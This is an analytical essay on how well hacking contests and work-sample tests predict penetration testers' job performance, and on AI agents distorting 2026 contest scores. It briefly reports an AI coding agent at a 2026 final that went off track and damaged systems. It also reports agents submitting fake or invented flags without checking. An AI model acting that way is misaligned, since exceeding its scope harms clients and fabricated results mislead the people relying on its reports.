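Carnegie Mellon dominates the best-known ordinary contest, DEF CON, but won none of the nine CPTC finals from 2017 to January 2026. AM 590 The Answer's *Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON* lists results that put the university's team first or second in every DEF CON final from 2017 to 2025. Stanford won three of the CPTC finals, Cal Poly Pomona won two, and RIT, Dakota State, UC Irvine and Jordan's Princess Sumaya University for Technology won one each. If CPTC and ordinary contests measured much the same thing, the same universities might be expected to do well in both.

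This is weak evidence that the contests reward different skills, because Carnegie Mellon may not have entered. The teams also aren't comparable, since a CPTC team consists of full-time students from one institution, while DEF CON teams recruit more widely. Georgia Tech, for example, has reported having its own people on several of the leading DEF CON teams.

CPTC results look more like those of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students keep a company's network running while professionals attack it. In the 2022 and 2023 results on National CCDC's *Past Winners*, five of the six top-three places went to universities that have also reached the top three in CPTC. Perhaps both contests reward people who can work under business constraints. Or perhaps a few universities with good clubs and coaches enter both, as at Stanford, where the same person coaches both teams.

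Stanford's record also shows that a team's placing reveals little about any one member. The rosters in Stanford Applied Cyber's *Penetration Testing* show that the university won in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and came second in the next four finals. By the last of those finals, in January 2024, nobody from the 2019 roster remained, but the coach was the same. Stanford teams also repeatedly found zero-days in the software on the client's network. The organisers think the students noted which products the client used at the regional round and researched them before the final, a method that later teams can reuse after those students leave.

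A team's results still depend on who is in it. The University of Massachusetts Amherst came third in January 2024, lost four of its six members to graduation and did poorly in the next final. But an outsider can't tell from the results which members, if any, had been the strong ones. Members divide the work, as they do in other contests, and Massachusetts once had a psychology student on its team. An employer who sees a CPTC win on a CV could ask the candidate which findings were theirs and read the team's report, since the organisers publish reports from the finals.

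In January 2026, credit became even harder to assign because the organisers gave the teams access to Claude Code, an AI coding agent made by Anthropic. The Massachusetts competitor says that Claude Code cracked a password hash the team had worked on for a day, then gained full control of a server. It also went off track often enough to need regular supervision. The organisers waived penalties for any damage it did, so that year's scores measured restraint less well than earlier ones.

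### Employers' complaints

Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the Swiss testing firm High-Tech Bridge, argued against hiring on contest results in a 2015 Information Security Buzz article. He had seen many penetration tests in which contest players used a single vulnerability to get at everything else. In their reports, they showed off the stolen source code and databases but left out simple flaws elsewhere, because they thought taking all the confidential data would impress the customer. He wrote that few customers would pay for such a test.

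Kolochenko's other complaints concern conduct and judgement. A contest team that crashes a system might lose some points, but a tester who does so could cost a client millions. Contest players look for hints about what a puzzle's author had in mind, whereas a tester has to understand how the client's business works. Clients also exclude some systems from a test because they already know those systems are weak and don't want to pay for the same finding again. Kolochenko had seen several professional contest players treat a test as a game with "no limits". They gained full control of machines, but their customers were about to sue them for attacking the wrong ones.

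He would "definitely prefer" an experienced penetration tester to a contest champion, but between otherwise equal candidates he would count contest experience as a plus. He thought contests sharpened technical skills and could help a player see a problem in an unusual way. He quotes Yan Borboën, a partner at the consultancy PwC Switzerland, who said that contests let people train and show their motivation, and that PwC sponsored one to find recruits. The twelve professionals Happe and Cito interviewed also found contest skills useful at work.

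Kolochenko saw the work and dealt with the customers, so his account is good evidence that these failures happen, but weak evidence of how often. He gives no numbers and doesn't compare contest players with other beginners, who may also miss flaws and go out of scope. His preference for experience over contest wins would make sense even if contests predicted performance fairly well, since a record of doing the job is usually a better guide than a test that resembles part of it.

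A more recent critic, who manages security testers and writes the newsletter Rigorous AppSec, doubts that contests are even good training. The critic looked up three studies that are Wikipedia's main citations for the claim that contests teach effectively. One had ten students and no comparison group, and the other two reported no results. The critic argues that beginners learn complex skills faster from expert instruction than by working things out alone, and prefers exercises that teach a technique before people have to use it. This criticism is about teaching and doesn't address whether contests can identify people who are already skilled.

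### Habits and missing abilities

Employers should care whether a contest player's faults are habits that a few months of supervised work would correct or signs that the player lacks an ability. The CPTC gives some idea of which faults practice can fix.

Attacking the wrong system seems to be a habit, but one that can persist despite a good deal of training. At the 2019 final, DinoBank's network contained a fake cryptocurrency site that linked to real sites running the same software. One team followed a link, attacked a real exchange and included the attack in its report. The organisers penalised several other teams for taking client data away between sessions. These students knew how to stay in scope and handle data, but under pressure they didn't check. A manager can require checks, such as having a colleague approve each target, but these have to start on a new tester's first day because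 one lapse can bring a lawsuit.

The Massachusetts team's penalties support the same conclusion. In its competitor's first season, the team twice wrote passwords on a whiteboard that was visible through a glass wall. The next year it pasted the client's login tokens into a public website. By the third season it had only one mishap, which it reported itself. That improvement is encouraging, but the team's membership changed over the period, and the waiver for Claude Code applied in the last season.

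A careful tester can still crash a system by not knowing how little traffic it can take. The January 2022 client had a warehouse that ran on simulated industrial controllers, which failed easily under heavy traffic. The organisers asked each team for a plan to test the controllers safely before adding them to the scope, but many teams overwhelmed them anyway. Learning to admit an outage is easier, and the organiser who ran the help desk gave better marks to teams that did so than to teams that denied it.

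Stopping after one decisive exploit is probably the easiest fault to correct, because it is a habit people learn from contests, where they can stop once they have the flag. A manager can tell a new tester to keep looking, and can return a report that covers only one route in. Finding most of the vulnerabilities is harder, as the DinoBank results show, and so is working across a whole network after practising on single machines. Both require knowledge that ordinary contests seldom exercise and that a manager can't supply with a reminder.

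Some people seem able to learn writing and presenting within a year. All six members of UC Irvine's winning team were new to the CPTC. The club began forming the team in spring 2025, and its members practised technical writing and presenting alongside hacking, with advice from a professional tester. They won the following January. They had come through tryouts, so their progress may reflect what able and willing students can do more than what the average contest player can. A judge at the 2017 final wrote in Security Intelligence's *CPTC 2017* (2017) that he or she had seen many paid firms give presentations less than half as polished as the students'.

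Understanding a client's business is likely to take longest to learn. Some teams in 2019 reported DinoBank's cash machines as fraudulent because they dispensed Jamaican money, which the organisers had used to save costs. Better hacking skills would not have prevented that mistake. Many professionals seem to have the same gap. In a 2015 industry survey that Kolochenko cites, 72% of respondents named the ability to understand the business as the biggest skill gap among security professionals.

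If most of the faults are habits, how well contest results appear to predict job performance would depend on when employers rated the testers. Ratings from the first month would largely reflect staying in scope, paperwork and manners, and a champion may be no better at these than any other beginner. After a year of supervision, most new testers would have learned them, and technical skill would explain more of the differences in their ratings. A study that stopped too early could therefore find that contest rank predicts almost nothing, even if it predicts later performance quite well.

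## Hiring by hacking challenge at Matasano and by contest record at Google

Employers see how the people they hire turn out, so they could check whether contest results predict job performance. The man who designed the hiring process at Matasano, an American software security firm, said that the firm hired almost entirely on the results of hacking challenges and was very pleased with the people it got. A research director at Google said that winners of programming contests had done worse in their jobs than other employees, but programmers are at best an analogy for hackers. Neither firm published its data.

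### The trading-system test

Matasano's clients paid it to find flaws in their software, so it needed people who could both write programs and break them. Thomas Ptacek, who ran its recruiting, argues in *The Hiring Post* (2015) that CVs and ordinary interviews select people who talk well about this work, including many who can't do it. His team decided to have candidates do the work instead.

Candidates first spoke by phone for 30 to 45 minutes with a director, who explained every stage of the process and asked a few gentle technical questions. The firm sent people who knew little about security a study guide and about $80 worth of books, and they could continue whenever they felt ready. Candidates then took the tests at home, in their own time, with technical support from the firm.

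For one test, the team wrote a small electronic trading system in a couple of hundred lines of code and asked candidates to find its flaws. The system used a binary message format that the team had invented, so no existing hacking tool could read or send its messages. Candidates had to work out how to get at the raw messages, decipher the format, and write their own program to attack the system.

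The firm still interviewed candidates, but interviewers now took each one through the same three scripted exercises, such as talking through a penetration test of an application, and wrote down the results. Ptacek says interviewers hated the script. The firm compared the answers with those of successful members of the team, and it ignored all but the worst results from telephone screening. It also dropped tests that turned out to be useless. Candidates enjoyed writing a fuzzing tool, for example, but the staff almost never learned anything from the code.

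According to Ptacek, the average time from introduction to decision fell from more than a month to two weeks. While he ran recruiting, the team multiplied in size, and nobody quit or was fired until he left himself. He says the trading-system test "out-predicts any interview we've ever done". His favourite example is Alex, a recruit with an unremarkable CV. A few months after joining, Alex wrote a working attack on a digital signature scheme in two days. Ptacek had thought the attack too hard for the team to attempt. Other good hires had been systems administrators or had written business software for insurance companies.

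These stories are good evidence that the process found some capable people whom a CV filter would have rejected, but much weaker evidence that test scores predicted performance. Ptacek doesn't say how many people the firm hired, how it rated their work, or how closely the ratings followed the scores. Nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. The firm also changed several things at once, so the free books, the friendly first call or the scripted interviews could have produced much of the improvement.

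Retention is a poor measure of performance, because people may stay in a job for the pay or their colleagues, and a manager may be slow to dismiss a weak employee. In the meta-analysis *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues, 2025), test scores correlated 0.30 with job performance but only -0.09 with leaving. A knowledge test is not a hacking challenge, but the difference between these correlations suggests that a firm could keep all its staff without having picked them especially well.

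Ptacek also had a commercial reason to praise his hiring process, though that doesn't make his account false. Three days after his post appeared, *Announcing Starfighter* (2015) introduced his new company, which planned to find programmers through a game and introduce the best players to employers. The announcement told employers that "the science of hiring practices is settled" in favour of work-sample tests.

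### Microcorruption and the difference between a challenge and a rank

Matasano also ran a public contest, described in Hackaday's *Microcorruption Embedded CTF* (2014). Matasano and the payments company Square invented an electronic lock, which players had to open to steal bearer bonds. In a web browser, players could read the lock's machine code, watch its memory change, and run the program one instruction at a time until they found an input that opened it. The lock was fictional, but its code was written for a real family of chips. In Square's launch post, *Capture The Flag* (Quigley), the company's head of information security told readers that they needed only curiosity and time, and invited anyone who wanted to do such work for a living to get in touch.

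Microcorruption, which Ptacek calls "a hiring CTF", was probably better at attracting candidates than at assessing them. He has written elsewhere that Matasano judged candidates' technical ability mostly by two other exercises, one on a web application and one on a custom protocol. *The Hiring Post* doesn't mention Microcorruption, so his praise for the trading-system test isn't evidence of how well the public contest assessed candidates.

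Everyone who took Matasano's trading-system test did the same task alone, and the firm graded the result against a fixed scoring guide. The task came from the job, since Matasano's staff tested clients' unfamiliar systems without ready-made tools. A contest rank, by contrast, depends on how rivals and usually teammates perform, and the puzzles may have little to do with the job an employer wants to fill.

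Microcorruption falls somewhere in between. A player can work through it alone and without a deadline. In *Check out our new Microcorruption challenges!* (2022), NCC Group, which had bought Matasano, announced levels based on kinds of vulnerability it had found in real products. According to the announcement, players would not have to wire up hardware or take apart a large, complex system, which makes the puzzles easier to play but removes some of the work that a hardware tester is paid to do.

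A public challenge also becomes less useful as a test once solutions circulate. *MicroCorruption* (2014) is a short post by a student whose professor had set the 19 levels as homework. The student began publishing solutions and took them down after people objected that this was unethical, but an employer can't count on every player to do the same.

Even the trading-system test covered only part of a penetration tester's job. As Ptacek describes it, candidates did not have to write a client report or stay within an agreed scope. Later, at a firm called Latacora, he helped design a challenge that he considers better than Matasano's. Candidates get login details for a company's cloud systems and return a list of the vulnerabilities they find in the application and the network. Unlike a single flag, the list shows which vulnerabilities a candidate missed.

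### What work-sample tests predict

Researchers have tested work samples in many other occupations. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on hiring and ranked work-sample tests first, reporting a correlation of 0.54 with job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered most of the estimates, some substantially.

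| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The new figure for work samples is 0.33, the same value used earlier to illustrate a hiring test. At 0.33, about 73% of the top-scoring tenth of applicants would do well in the job, compared with about 86% at the old figure of 0.54. The revision therefore roughly doubles the expected share of bad hires in that group, from 14% to 27%.

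Most of the attention has gone to range restriction. Scores usually vary less among employees than among applicants, which makes a test look less predictive than it was. Researchers correct for this by raising the correlation, by an amount that depends on how the employer selected people. If it hired the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores falls to 60% of its original size, and the correction is large. If it hired people some other way and a researcher tested them later, the spread usually shrinks by less than 10%. According to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses tested existing employees, but earlier researchers had applied the large correction to every study.

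This explains much of the fall for interviews and mental ability tests, but not for work samples. Schmidt and Hunter state in a note that they could not correct the work-sample figure for range restriction, so there was no correction to remove. The work-sample estimate fell because the data changed. The old figure goes back to a 1974 review, which Sackett and colleagues replaced with *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth and colleagues, 2005), covering 54 studies. The average correlation in those studies was 0.26. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and adjusting for this unreliability in performance ratings raises the correlation to 0.33.

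Other researchers think Sackett and colleagues correct too little, and *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* disputes their assumption that restriction is small in studies of existing employees. This dispute makes little difference to the estimate for work samples. Of the 54 studies, 53 tested existing employees, but when Sackett and colleagues tried a correction for indirect restriction, the estimate rose only to 0.36.

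The research supports Matasano's general approach. The top methods in the new ranking are mostly job-specific and include both structured interviews and work samples. Ptacek's scripted exercises were a kind of structured interview, so they may have been as useful as the work samples he admired, even though he wanted to make that part of the process almost pointless. His claim that even the flimsiest work sample beats an interview seems right for the average unstructured interview but wrong for a good structured one.

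The last row of the table is also relevant to an employer who prefers experience to contest wins, because it shows that years of experience predict very little by themselves. If a penetration tester's past is a good guide, it is because of the tester's reports and what former clients say, and a long career doesn't guarantee that either will be good.

The estimate for work samples doesn't directly apply to contests, because it averages results from tests that researchers designed to resemble particular jobs, and a contest puzzle may resemble only a small part of a job. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what someone can do while making a full effort for a short time, from typical performance over a longer period. Contests measure something close to maximum performance. A client who pays for three weeks of careful testing relies on the tester's typical performance,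 which effort and patience affect much more.

Another limitation of work samples is that they suit people who already know how to do the job. Matasano addressed this by giving candidates books and unlimited preparation time, so its test may have measured willingness to study as well as existing skill. Willingness to study could be worth selecting for, but its possible influence is another reason not to credit the result to the hacking task alone.

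### Google's contest programmers

Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said in a talk that winning programming contests "was actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". *Berkson's paradox* (2015) quotes him and gives his explanation, that winners are used to hacking together a quick solution and moving on.

But Norvig later withdrew the claim. On the discussion site Hacker News, a commenter whom another user identifies as Norvig regrets the confusion and explains that the correlation held in a small initial data set, but that "after gathering more data, the correlation went away". He concludes that anyone who looks at enough rare events will find some false correlations and can then make up a story about them. By then the claim had circulated for years, and another user in the thread remembered hearing it from him in person in 2011.

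The original study may have measured participation in programming contests rather than success in them. Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's programming contest, Code Jam, gives some of the study's history in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017). In the mid-2000s, a team at Google built a statistical model to see which features of employees went with good performance. Having taken part in programming contests received a negative score. The model did not distinguish the winner of a major international contest from someone who had done badly in a regional round.

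Furrow adds that the score for a single feature in such a model means little because the features overlap. In an advertising model he worked on, the chance of a click appeared to drop when the user and the advertiser were both in Germany. Another feature, a German user seeing an ad with a German word in it, could already have accounted for the benefit of a shared country. Similarly, if contest players at Google tended to have strong mathematics degrees, and the model attributed their performance to the degree, the score for contests could be negative even if contest players did well overall.

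He acknowledges that his account is partly hearsay, and he had an interest in defending programming contests. But he experienced Google's hiring firsthand. The company hired him as an intern after a single telephone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam. He thinks Google gave contest results too much weight in those years, and that alone could have made contest players look like bad hires.

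### How hiring can reverse a correlation

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose each applicant has some contest skill, C, and some other skill, O, which covers everything else the job needs, such as patience and clear writing. C and O are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Job performance is 0.3C + 0.95O, so contest skill helps in this job, and it correlates 0.30 with performance among all applicants.

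The firm overrates contests. It adds C and O with equal weight and hires the top tenth of applicants, those with a total above 1.81. An applicant with a contest skill of 2 reaches the cutoff with an O of -0.19, slightly below average, and will perform at 0.42. An applicant with average contest skill needs an O of 1.81 to reach it and will perform at 1.72. The firm scores these two applicants equally, though the first will perform much worse.

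The same thing happens across all hires. The correlation can be calculated from the sum and difference of the two skills, C + O and C - O, which each have a variance of 2 among applicants. Hiring only the top tenth by the sum cuts its variance to about 0.34 but doesn't change the variance of the difference. Among hires, C and O therefore each have a variance of (0.34 + 2)/4, or about 0.58, and their covariance is (0.34 - 2)/4, or about -0.42. Two skills that were unrelated among applicants now have a correlation of -0.71, because people who were weak in one could only be hired if they were strong in the other.

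The covariance of C with performance is then 0.3 times 0.58, minus 0.95 times 0.42, or about -0.22. The first term reflects the benefit of contest skill, and the larger second term reflects the other skill that hires with high contest skill tend to lack. Dividing by the standard deviations among hires (0.76 for C and 0.59 for performance) gives a correlation of about -0.49. A manager who looked only at employees would conclude that contests produce bad workers, even though contest skill improves everyone's performance.

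Other people noticed this soon after Norvig's talk. *Berkson's paradox* gives the example of a university that accepts students whose contest and job scores total at least 150 out of 200. Among those accepted, the two scores have a correlation of about -0.48. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) describes a simulation in which the correlation stayed positive when the firm hired perfectly and turned negative when the firm gave contests too much weight.

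Even slightly overweighting contest skill can make the correlation negative. In the example with C and O, the right weight for contest skill is about 0.32 times the weight on other skill. If the firm used that weight, the correlation among hires would still fall from 0.30 to 0.13. At 0.39 times it would be zero, and above that it would be negative. So although Norvig's negative correlation vanished with more data, that doesn't show contest skill was useless among Google's applicants.

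*Interviewing* (2010) quotes an earlier interview in which Norvig described a similar but stranger result. One of the best signs that a Google employee would succeed was having received the worst possible score from one interviewer. People with such a score were probably hired only if something else about them was outstanding, so the result doesn't mean that employers should look for applicants who fail interviews.

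Overrating contests leads to weaker hires. In the example, the firm gives contest results and other skill equal weight, and its hires perform on average 1.56 standard deviations above the applicant mean. The figure would be 1.67 if the firm ignored contests and hired on other skill alone, and 1.76 if it used the right weights, which count contests only a little. The example assumes that the firm can measure other skill exactly. Real employers can't, and the worse their other information is, the more weight a contest result deserves.

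### Correcting for who was hired

If an employer has hired people on a test score alone, a standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants:

corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among hires, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of hires' scores. Suppose r is 0.20 and U is 2, which is roughly what happens when a firm hires the top-scoring quarter of applicants. The formula gives 0.40 divided by the square root of 1.12, or about 0.38. A test that looked weak among employees would then be a slightly better predictor than the average work sample.

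This correction might suit a firm like Matasano, which relied almost completely on its tests. Matasano would have needed only the scores of all its candidates and some ratings of the people it hired. The formula assumes that score and performance are linearly related and that performance varies equally around the line at every score.

The formula fails badly when an employer hires on several criteria, as Google did. In the example with C and O, where contest skill varies 1.31 times as much among applicants as among hires, it changes the correlation from -0.49 to -0.59, which is further from the true value among applicants, 0.30. A researcher studying contest players at a security firm would first have to find out how the firm weighed their contest results when hiring them.

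### How employers use contests now

Contests are easiest to justify as a way to meet candidates. Matasano also published a set of cryptography exercises, and Pinboard's *The Matasano Crypto Challenges* (2013), by a programmer who worked through them, calls them a teaching tool and a "baited hook". A contest used this way only has to attract some people who are worth testing properly, even if it ranks them inaccurately. It can also reach people, like Alex, whose CVs would never have got them an interview.

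Screening requires better evidence, because an employer who rejects people for a low score may lose good candidates without finding out. Some employers screen with their own private exercises instead of contest results. Kaplan-Moss, who writes about hiring engineers, recommends simulated "lab" environments for jobs such as penetration testing, and Latacora's cloud exercise is one example. A private exercise can match the job, and the employer can change it when answers leak. But when candidates do it at home, the employer can't be sure they worked alone or without an AI agent.

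A third use is to break ties, as Kolochenko would. This gives contests a small positive weight, which is sensible if they have any predictive value and limits the damage if they have none.

Practical certifications are an alternative to contest results on a CV. In the best known, OffSec's OSCP, candidates have long had about a day to break into a small set of machines and another day to write a report. For an employer hiring penetration testers, this has some clear advantages over a contest rank, because candidates work alone, the pass mark doesn't depend on rivals, and the report counts. But it is still an exam on deliberately vulnerable machines, and candidates don't have to avoid defenders or worry about upsetting a client.

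There is little evidence on how well such certificates predict performance. *Job Knowledge Tests*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, classes professional certification as a kind of job knowledge test. In the meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, knowledge tests used for certification correlated only 0.21 with job performance, compared with 0.47 for those used in selection or promotion. Tests written for one job also predicted performance better (0.36) than tests written for a whole occupation (0.21). These results come from professions such as law, medicine and teaching, and a practical hacking exam may predict performance better because candidates have to perform the task. Still, they are a reason to expect a test built around a firm's own work to predict performance better than a certificate or contest that serves the entire industry.

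A certificate also doesn't show how well someone did. If an exam's full scores correlated 0.33 with performance and half the candidates passed, knowing only who passed would reduce the correlation to about 0.26. Someone who barely passed on a fourth attempt has the same certificate as someone who finished in an afternoon. A contest scoreboard records these differences, but the Birmingham students' results suggest that differences near the top may do little to predict who writes the better report.

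## picoCTF 2026: competition scores when players use AI

The top fifty teams in picoCTF 2026 tied after solving every puzzle. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) compare six years of results in *Skill or Shortcut?*, a white paper from CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs the contest. They think AI is the main reason for the tie. They have no data on how entrants later performed at work, but their comparison helps show whether a score still reflects the abilities of the people who submitted the flags.

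The 2026 contest lasted ten days and drew 14,286 people in 2,978 teams, including 4,338 middle and high school students. The table covers the teams ranked 6 to 50, which solved most of the puzzles every year but were not the very best.

| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
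| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The contest lasted 14 days until 2024, so the 2026 teams did more in less time. The change was also sudden, because in 2025 these teams had solved a smaller share of the hard puzzles than in 2022 or 2024.

Weaker players improved too. Across the whole field, the solve rate for hard puzzles rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. Nearly half of active first-time entrants solved at least one hard puzzle, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. The median time to the first solve of a hard puzzle fell to five minutes in 2026, from a range of 40 to 340 minutes in earlier years. The higher solve rate is better evidence of a widespread change, because first-solve times depend only on the fastest team for each puzzle, and a few teams with good AI agents could have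 produced the drop.

### Identical scores and ranking by speed

Scores can't predict who will perform better unless they differ. When everyone has the same score, the standard deviation of the scores is zero, so their correlation with performance is undefined. An employer choosing among the fifty teams by score would do no better than choosing at random. The correction for range restriction doesn't solve this problem, because it requires some variation in the scores of the people measured.

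Reaching the top fifty may still be informative, since more than 2,900 teams didn't. Ties at the top also predate capable AI agents, as thirteen teams solved every challenge in 2019. But in 2026 an employer could no longer use the score to compare the teams just below the very best.

The organisers ranked the tied teams by finishing time, and one team took less than eight hours. Speed had always mattered in contests, but AI changes what makes a team fast. In *The CTF scene is dead* (kabir.au, 2026), a former member of a leading international team describes programs that start a separate AI agent on every puzzle, leaving people to work only on what remains after the first hour. A team's finishing time may then depend on how well it automates the work, how many agents it can afford, and whether its members are free when the contest opens.

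Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026) expect winning to depend increasingly on how much teams spend on AI subscriptions or hardware, which would favour professional teams over university ones. They think students will then use more AI to keep up and learn less from the puzzles. Their paper, *To Play or Not to Play*, draws on twenty years with ENOFLAG, a team at the Technical University of Berlin that has entered more than 200 contests.

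Apvrille (2026), an organiser of the French contest Ph0wn, reports in *CTFs and AI* that fewer than 30% of players who gave feedback had a paid AI account, but that nearly all the teams at a more competitive contest seemed to have one.

### How strongly the results point to AI

CyLab didn't observe which tools most players used. Kearns and colleagues infer that players used AI from the timing and size of the change, after considering whether easier puzzles, leaked answers or stronger entrants could explain it. Leaks usually produce a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, whereas the 2026 speed-up began as soon as the contest opened. The organisers also say the puzzles were about as hard as before, but that is their own judgement, and they have only one year of results since the change.

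Their argument against stronger entrants as an explanation is less convincing. They say a more talented field would have improved across the board, whereas returning players' relative progress fell. But a returning player's percentile depends on how everyone else scores, so an influx of talented newcomers would lower it.

The same problem affects the white paper's most striking comparison. Among players who returned on the same account before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile, compared with only 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some people who relied on AI may have failed to develop their own skills. They acknowledge that percentile gains are harder when other players are improving, but argue, without giving a calculation, that this can't explain the whole 43-point gap. First-time entrants in 2026 solved four times as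 many hard puzzles, on average, as those in 2021, so a returning player who solved three times as many as before could still have fallen in the rankings.

The two groups differ in other ways. The earlier one contains 800 players who competed in both 2021 and 2022. The organisers had expanded the beginners' track for the 2022 contest, which may have attracted weaker newcomers and raised everyone else's percentile. The later group contains 3,824 players and includes people who returned in 2024 and 2025, when top scores still looked fairly normal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI stopped people learning.

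AI is still the most likely explanation for the 2026 scores. Some players told the organisers that their agents had picked up fake flags from websites and submitted them without checking. There is more direct evidence from other contests. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in a contest for companies' security teams, the number of teams that solved every puzzle rose from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026. Seventeen of the top 25 teams in 2026 had registered accounts for AI agents. However, the puzzles changed between years, and registered agents earned only 4.6% of all points.

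CyLab has a stake in how people interpret its results because it is turning picoCTF into a teaching platform, CyLab Security Academy, and developing badges that it hopes will be more informative to employers than a contest rank. That is a reason to be cautious about its proposed remedy, but it gives little reason to doubt the scores.

### What a novice can do with an agent

A small Austrian study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), suggests how far a person's score can diverge from their unaided ability. One of its two authors, a computer science student, had about six years' experience with IT systems but had never played in a hacking contest. Using an AI agent framework called CAI, the student practised on beginners' puzzles and then tried five from the previous year's national contest.

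The student solved four of the five puzzles, including a hard reverse-engineering one that took four hours. A beginners' puzzle took seven hours, partly because the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly. Contest players who answered a survey averaged less than two hours on it. The student gave up on a cryptography puzzle after ten hours and 20 failed attempts.

Schachner and Wachter place these results within the range of intermediate players on several puzzles. Yet at the end of the nearly year-long study, the student reported being able to do beginner-level tasks alone and possibly needing help with advanced techniques. An employer who saw only the four flags could easily have expected more skill than the student reported.

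The comparison is rough because only 29 players answered the survey, with as few as four answering for some puzzles, and they estimated their own times. Many also used AI in some way. The student's IT background probably helped, so a complete beginner might have done worse.

However, the student mostly used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found a large change since then. In an earlier RAND study, people with chatbots from August 2025 had almost never solved the harder puzzles in eight hours. For the 2026 study, researchers gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The researchers ran the agent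 themselves, but a novice who could install it could have typed much the same prompts.

### Bans, divisions and explanations

RITSEC, a contest run from Rochester Institute of Technology, banned players from using AI to solve its 2026 puzzles. sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), by the organiser in charge of puzzles, explains how the organisers tried to enforce the ban. Some puzzles were easy for an AI model but would take a skilled person 20 to 30 minutes, so very fast solutions made the organisers suspicious. They asked the teams they suspected to explain their work. Honest players usually did so enthusiastically, while many others sent polished text that an AI model had plainly written. The clearest sign of cheating was a plausible but invented flag, which models produce when they get stuck.

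The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, although they closely checked only those near the top. Thirty-six of CTFtime's top 50 teams entered, and the organisers disqualified all but eight of them. They may have made mistakes, but they reversed only one decision after about twenty appeals. In some teams, a few members had used AI and lied to their teammates about it. A formal ban on AI therefore gives little assurance that a high-ranking team, or any particular member of it, worked unaided.

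LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, bans even AI autocomplete but relies on trust to enforce the ban. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* states that no rule can be fully enforced while people play on their own machines. Supervision is easier at an in-person final, but Apvrille points out that players can get around a blocked network with a mobile phone connection. Players at LakeCTF's on-site final told EPFL that the ban made the contest more enjoyable.

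Other contests separate players by how they use AI, or allow it openly. UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026) describes two divisions with identical puzzles. The regular division allows autonomous agents and offers prizes. The other allows chatbots for learning and debugging but not agents that solve a whole puzzle, and it offers no prizes, so as not to reward cheating. The 2026 DEF CON qualifier allowed AI as long as people led the work, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), an account by members of a Brazilian team. The team declared its own AI policy as "HumanLedAi". OWASP, a software security foundation, runs an in-person contest at DEF CON, and its *The Fine Print* encourages players to use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities. Employers now need to know a contest's rules on AI, and how it enforced them, before they can interpret a result.

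A third approach is to grade how players reached the answer. CSAW, the New York University contest, has a separate competition for solving puzzles with AI. In 2025, creativity counted for 50% of the score, puzzles solved for 30% and presentation for 20%, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education*. Teams had to submit complete records of their conversations with the AI or of their agents' actions, and they got no points for a flag that the records didn't explain. Schneider and colleagues similarly suggest asking for the prompts that solve a puzzle. Kearns and colleagues recommend written or oral explanations and more local contests, where people can see how others work.

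A spoken explanation is harder to fake than a flag, but Apvrille notes that a player can rehearse a talk written by an AI model. An interviewer could make faking it harder by asking unexpected follow-up questions, such as whether the attack would still work if one detail of the puzzle changed.

Some security companies are also responding. OtterSec, which says its team would not exist without contests, has become more selective about sponsoring Jeopardy events. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) offers $100,000 for contests that measure how well a solution works instead of only whether a team found one. In Debono's example, teams took apart a shooting game and wrote cheats and bots to beat one another. Debono also suggests live rounds in which players share their screens and can't use AI. Hack The Box, which sells security training, advises employers to make less experienced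 staff explain, test and validate results they obtain with AI. These responses concern sponsorship and training, and they don't show how many employers now treat contest results differently when hiring.

### Directing AI as part of the job

Professionals use AI too, so a test that bans it may resemble the job less than one that allows it. On this view, a high AI-assisted score shows that someone can choose good tools, give them the right information and notice their mistakes. Apvrille argues that this takes skill. On one set of Ph0wn puzzles, one team reported that AI had done everything, while three said it hadn't helped at all.

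In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 players an AI assistant during a 24-hour contest on a university campus and recorded what they typed. Players who knew little about contest topics but had used AI for security puzzles before got competitive scores. Those with moderate knowledge but little experience using AI this way solved few puzzles. The best scorers generally had both. Poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did.

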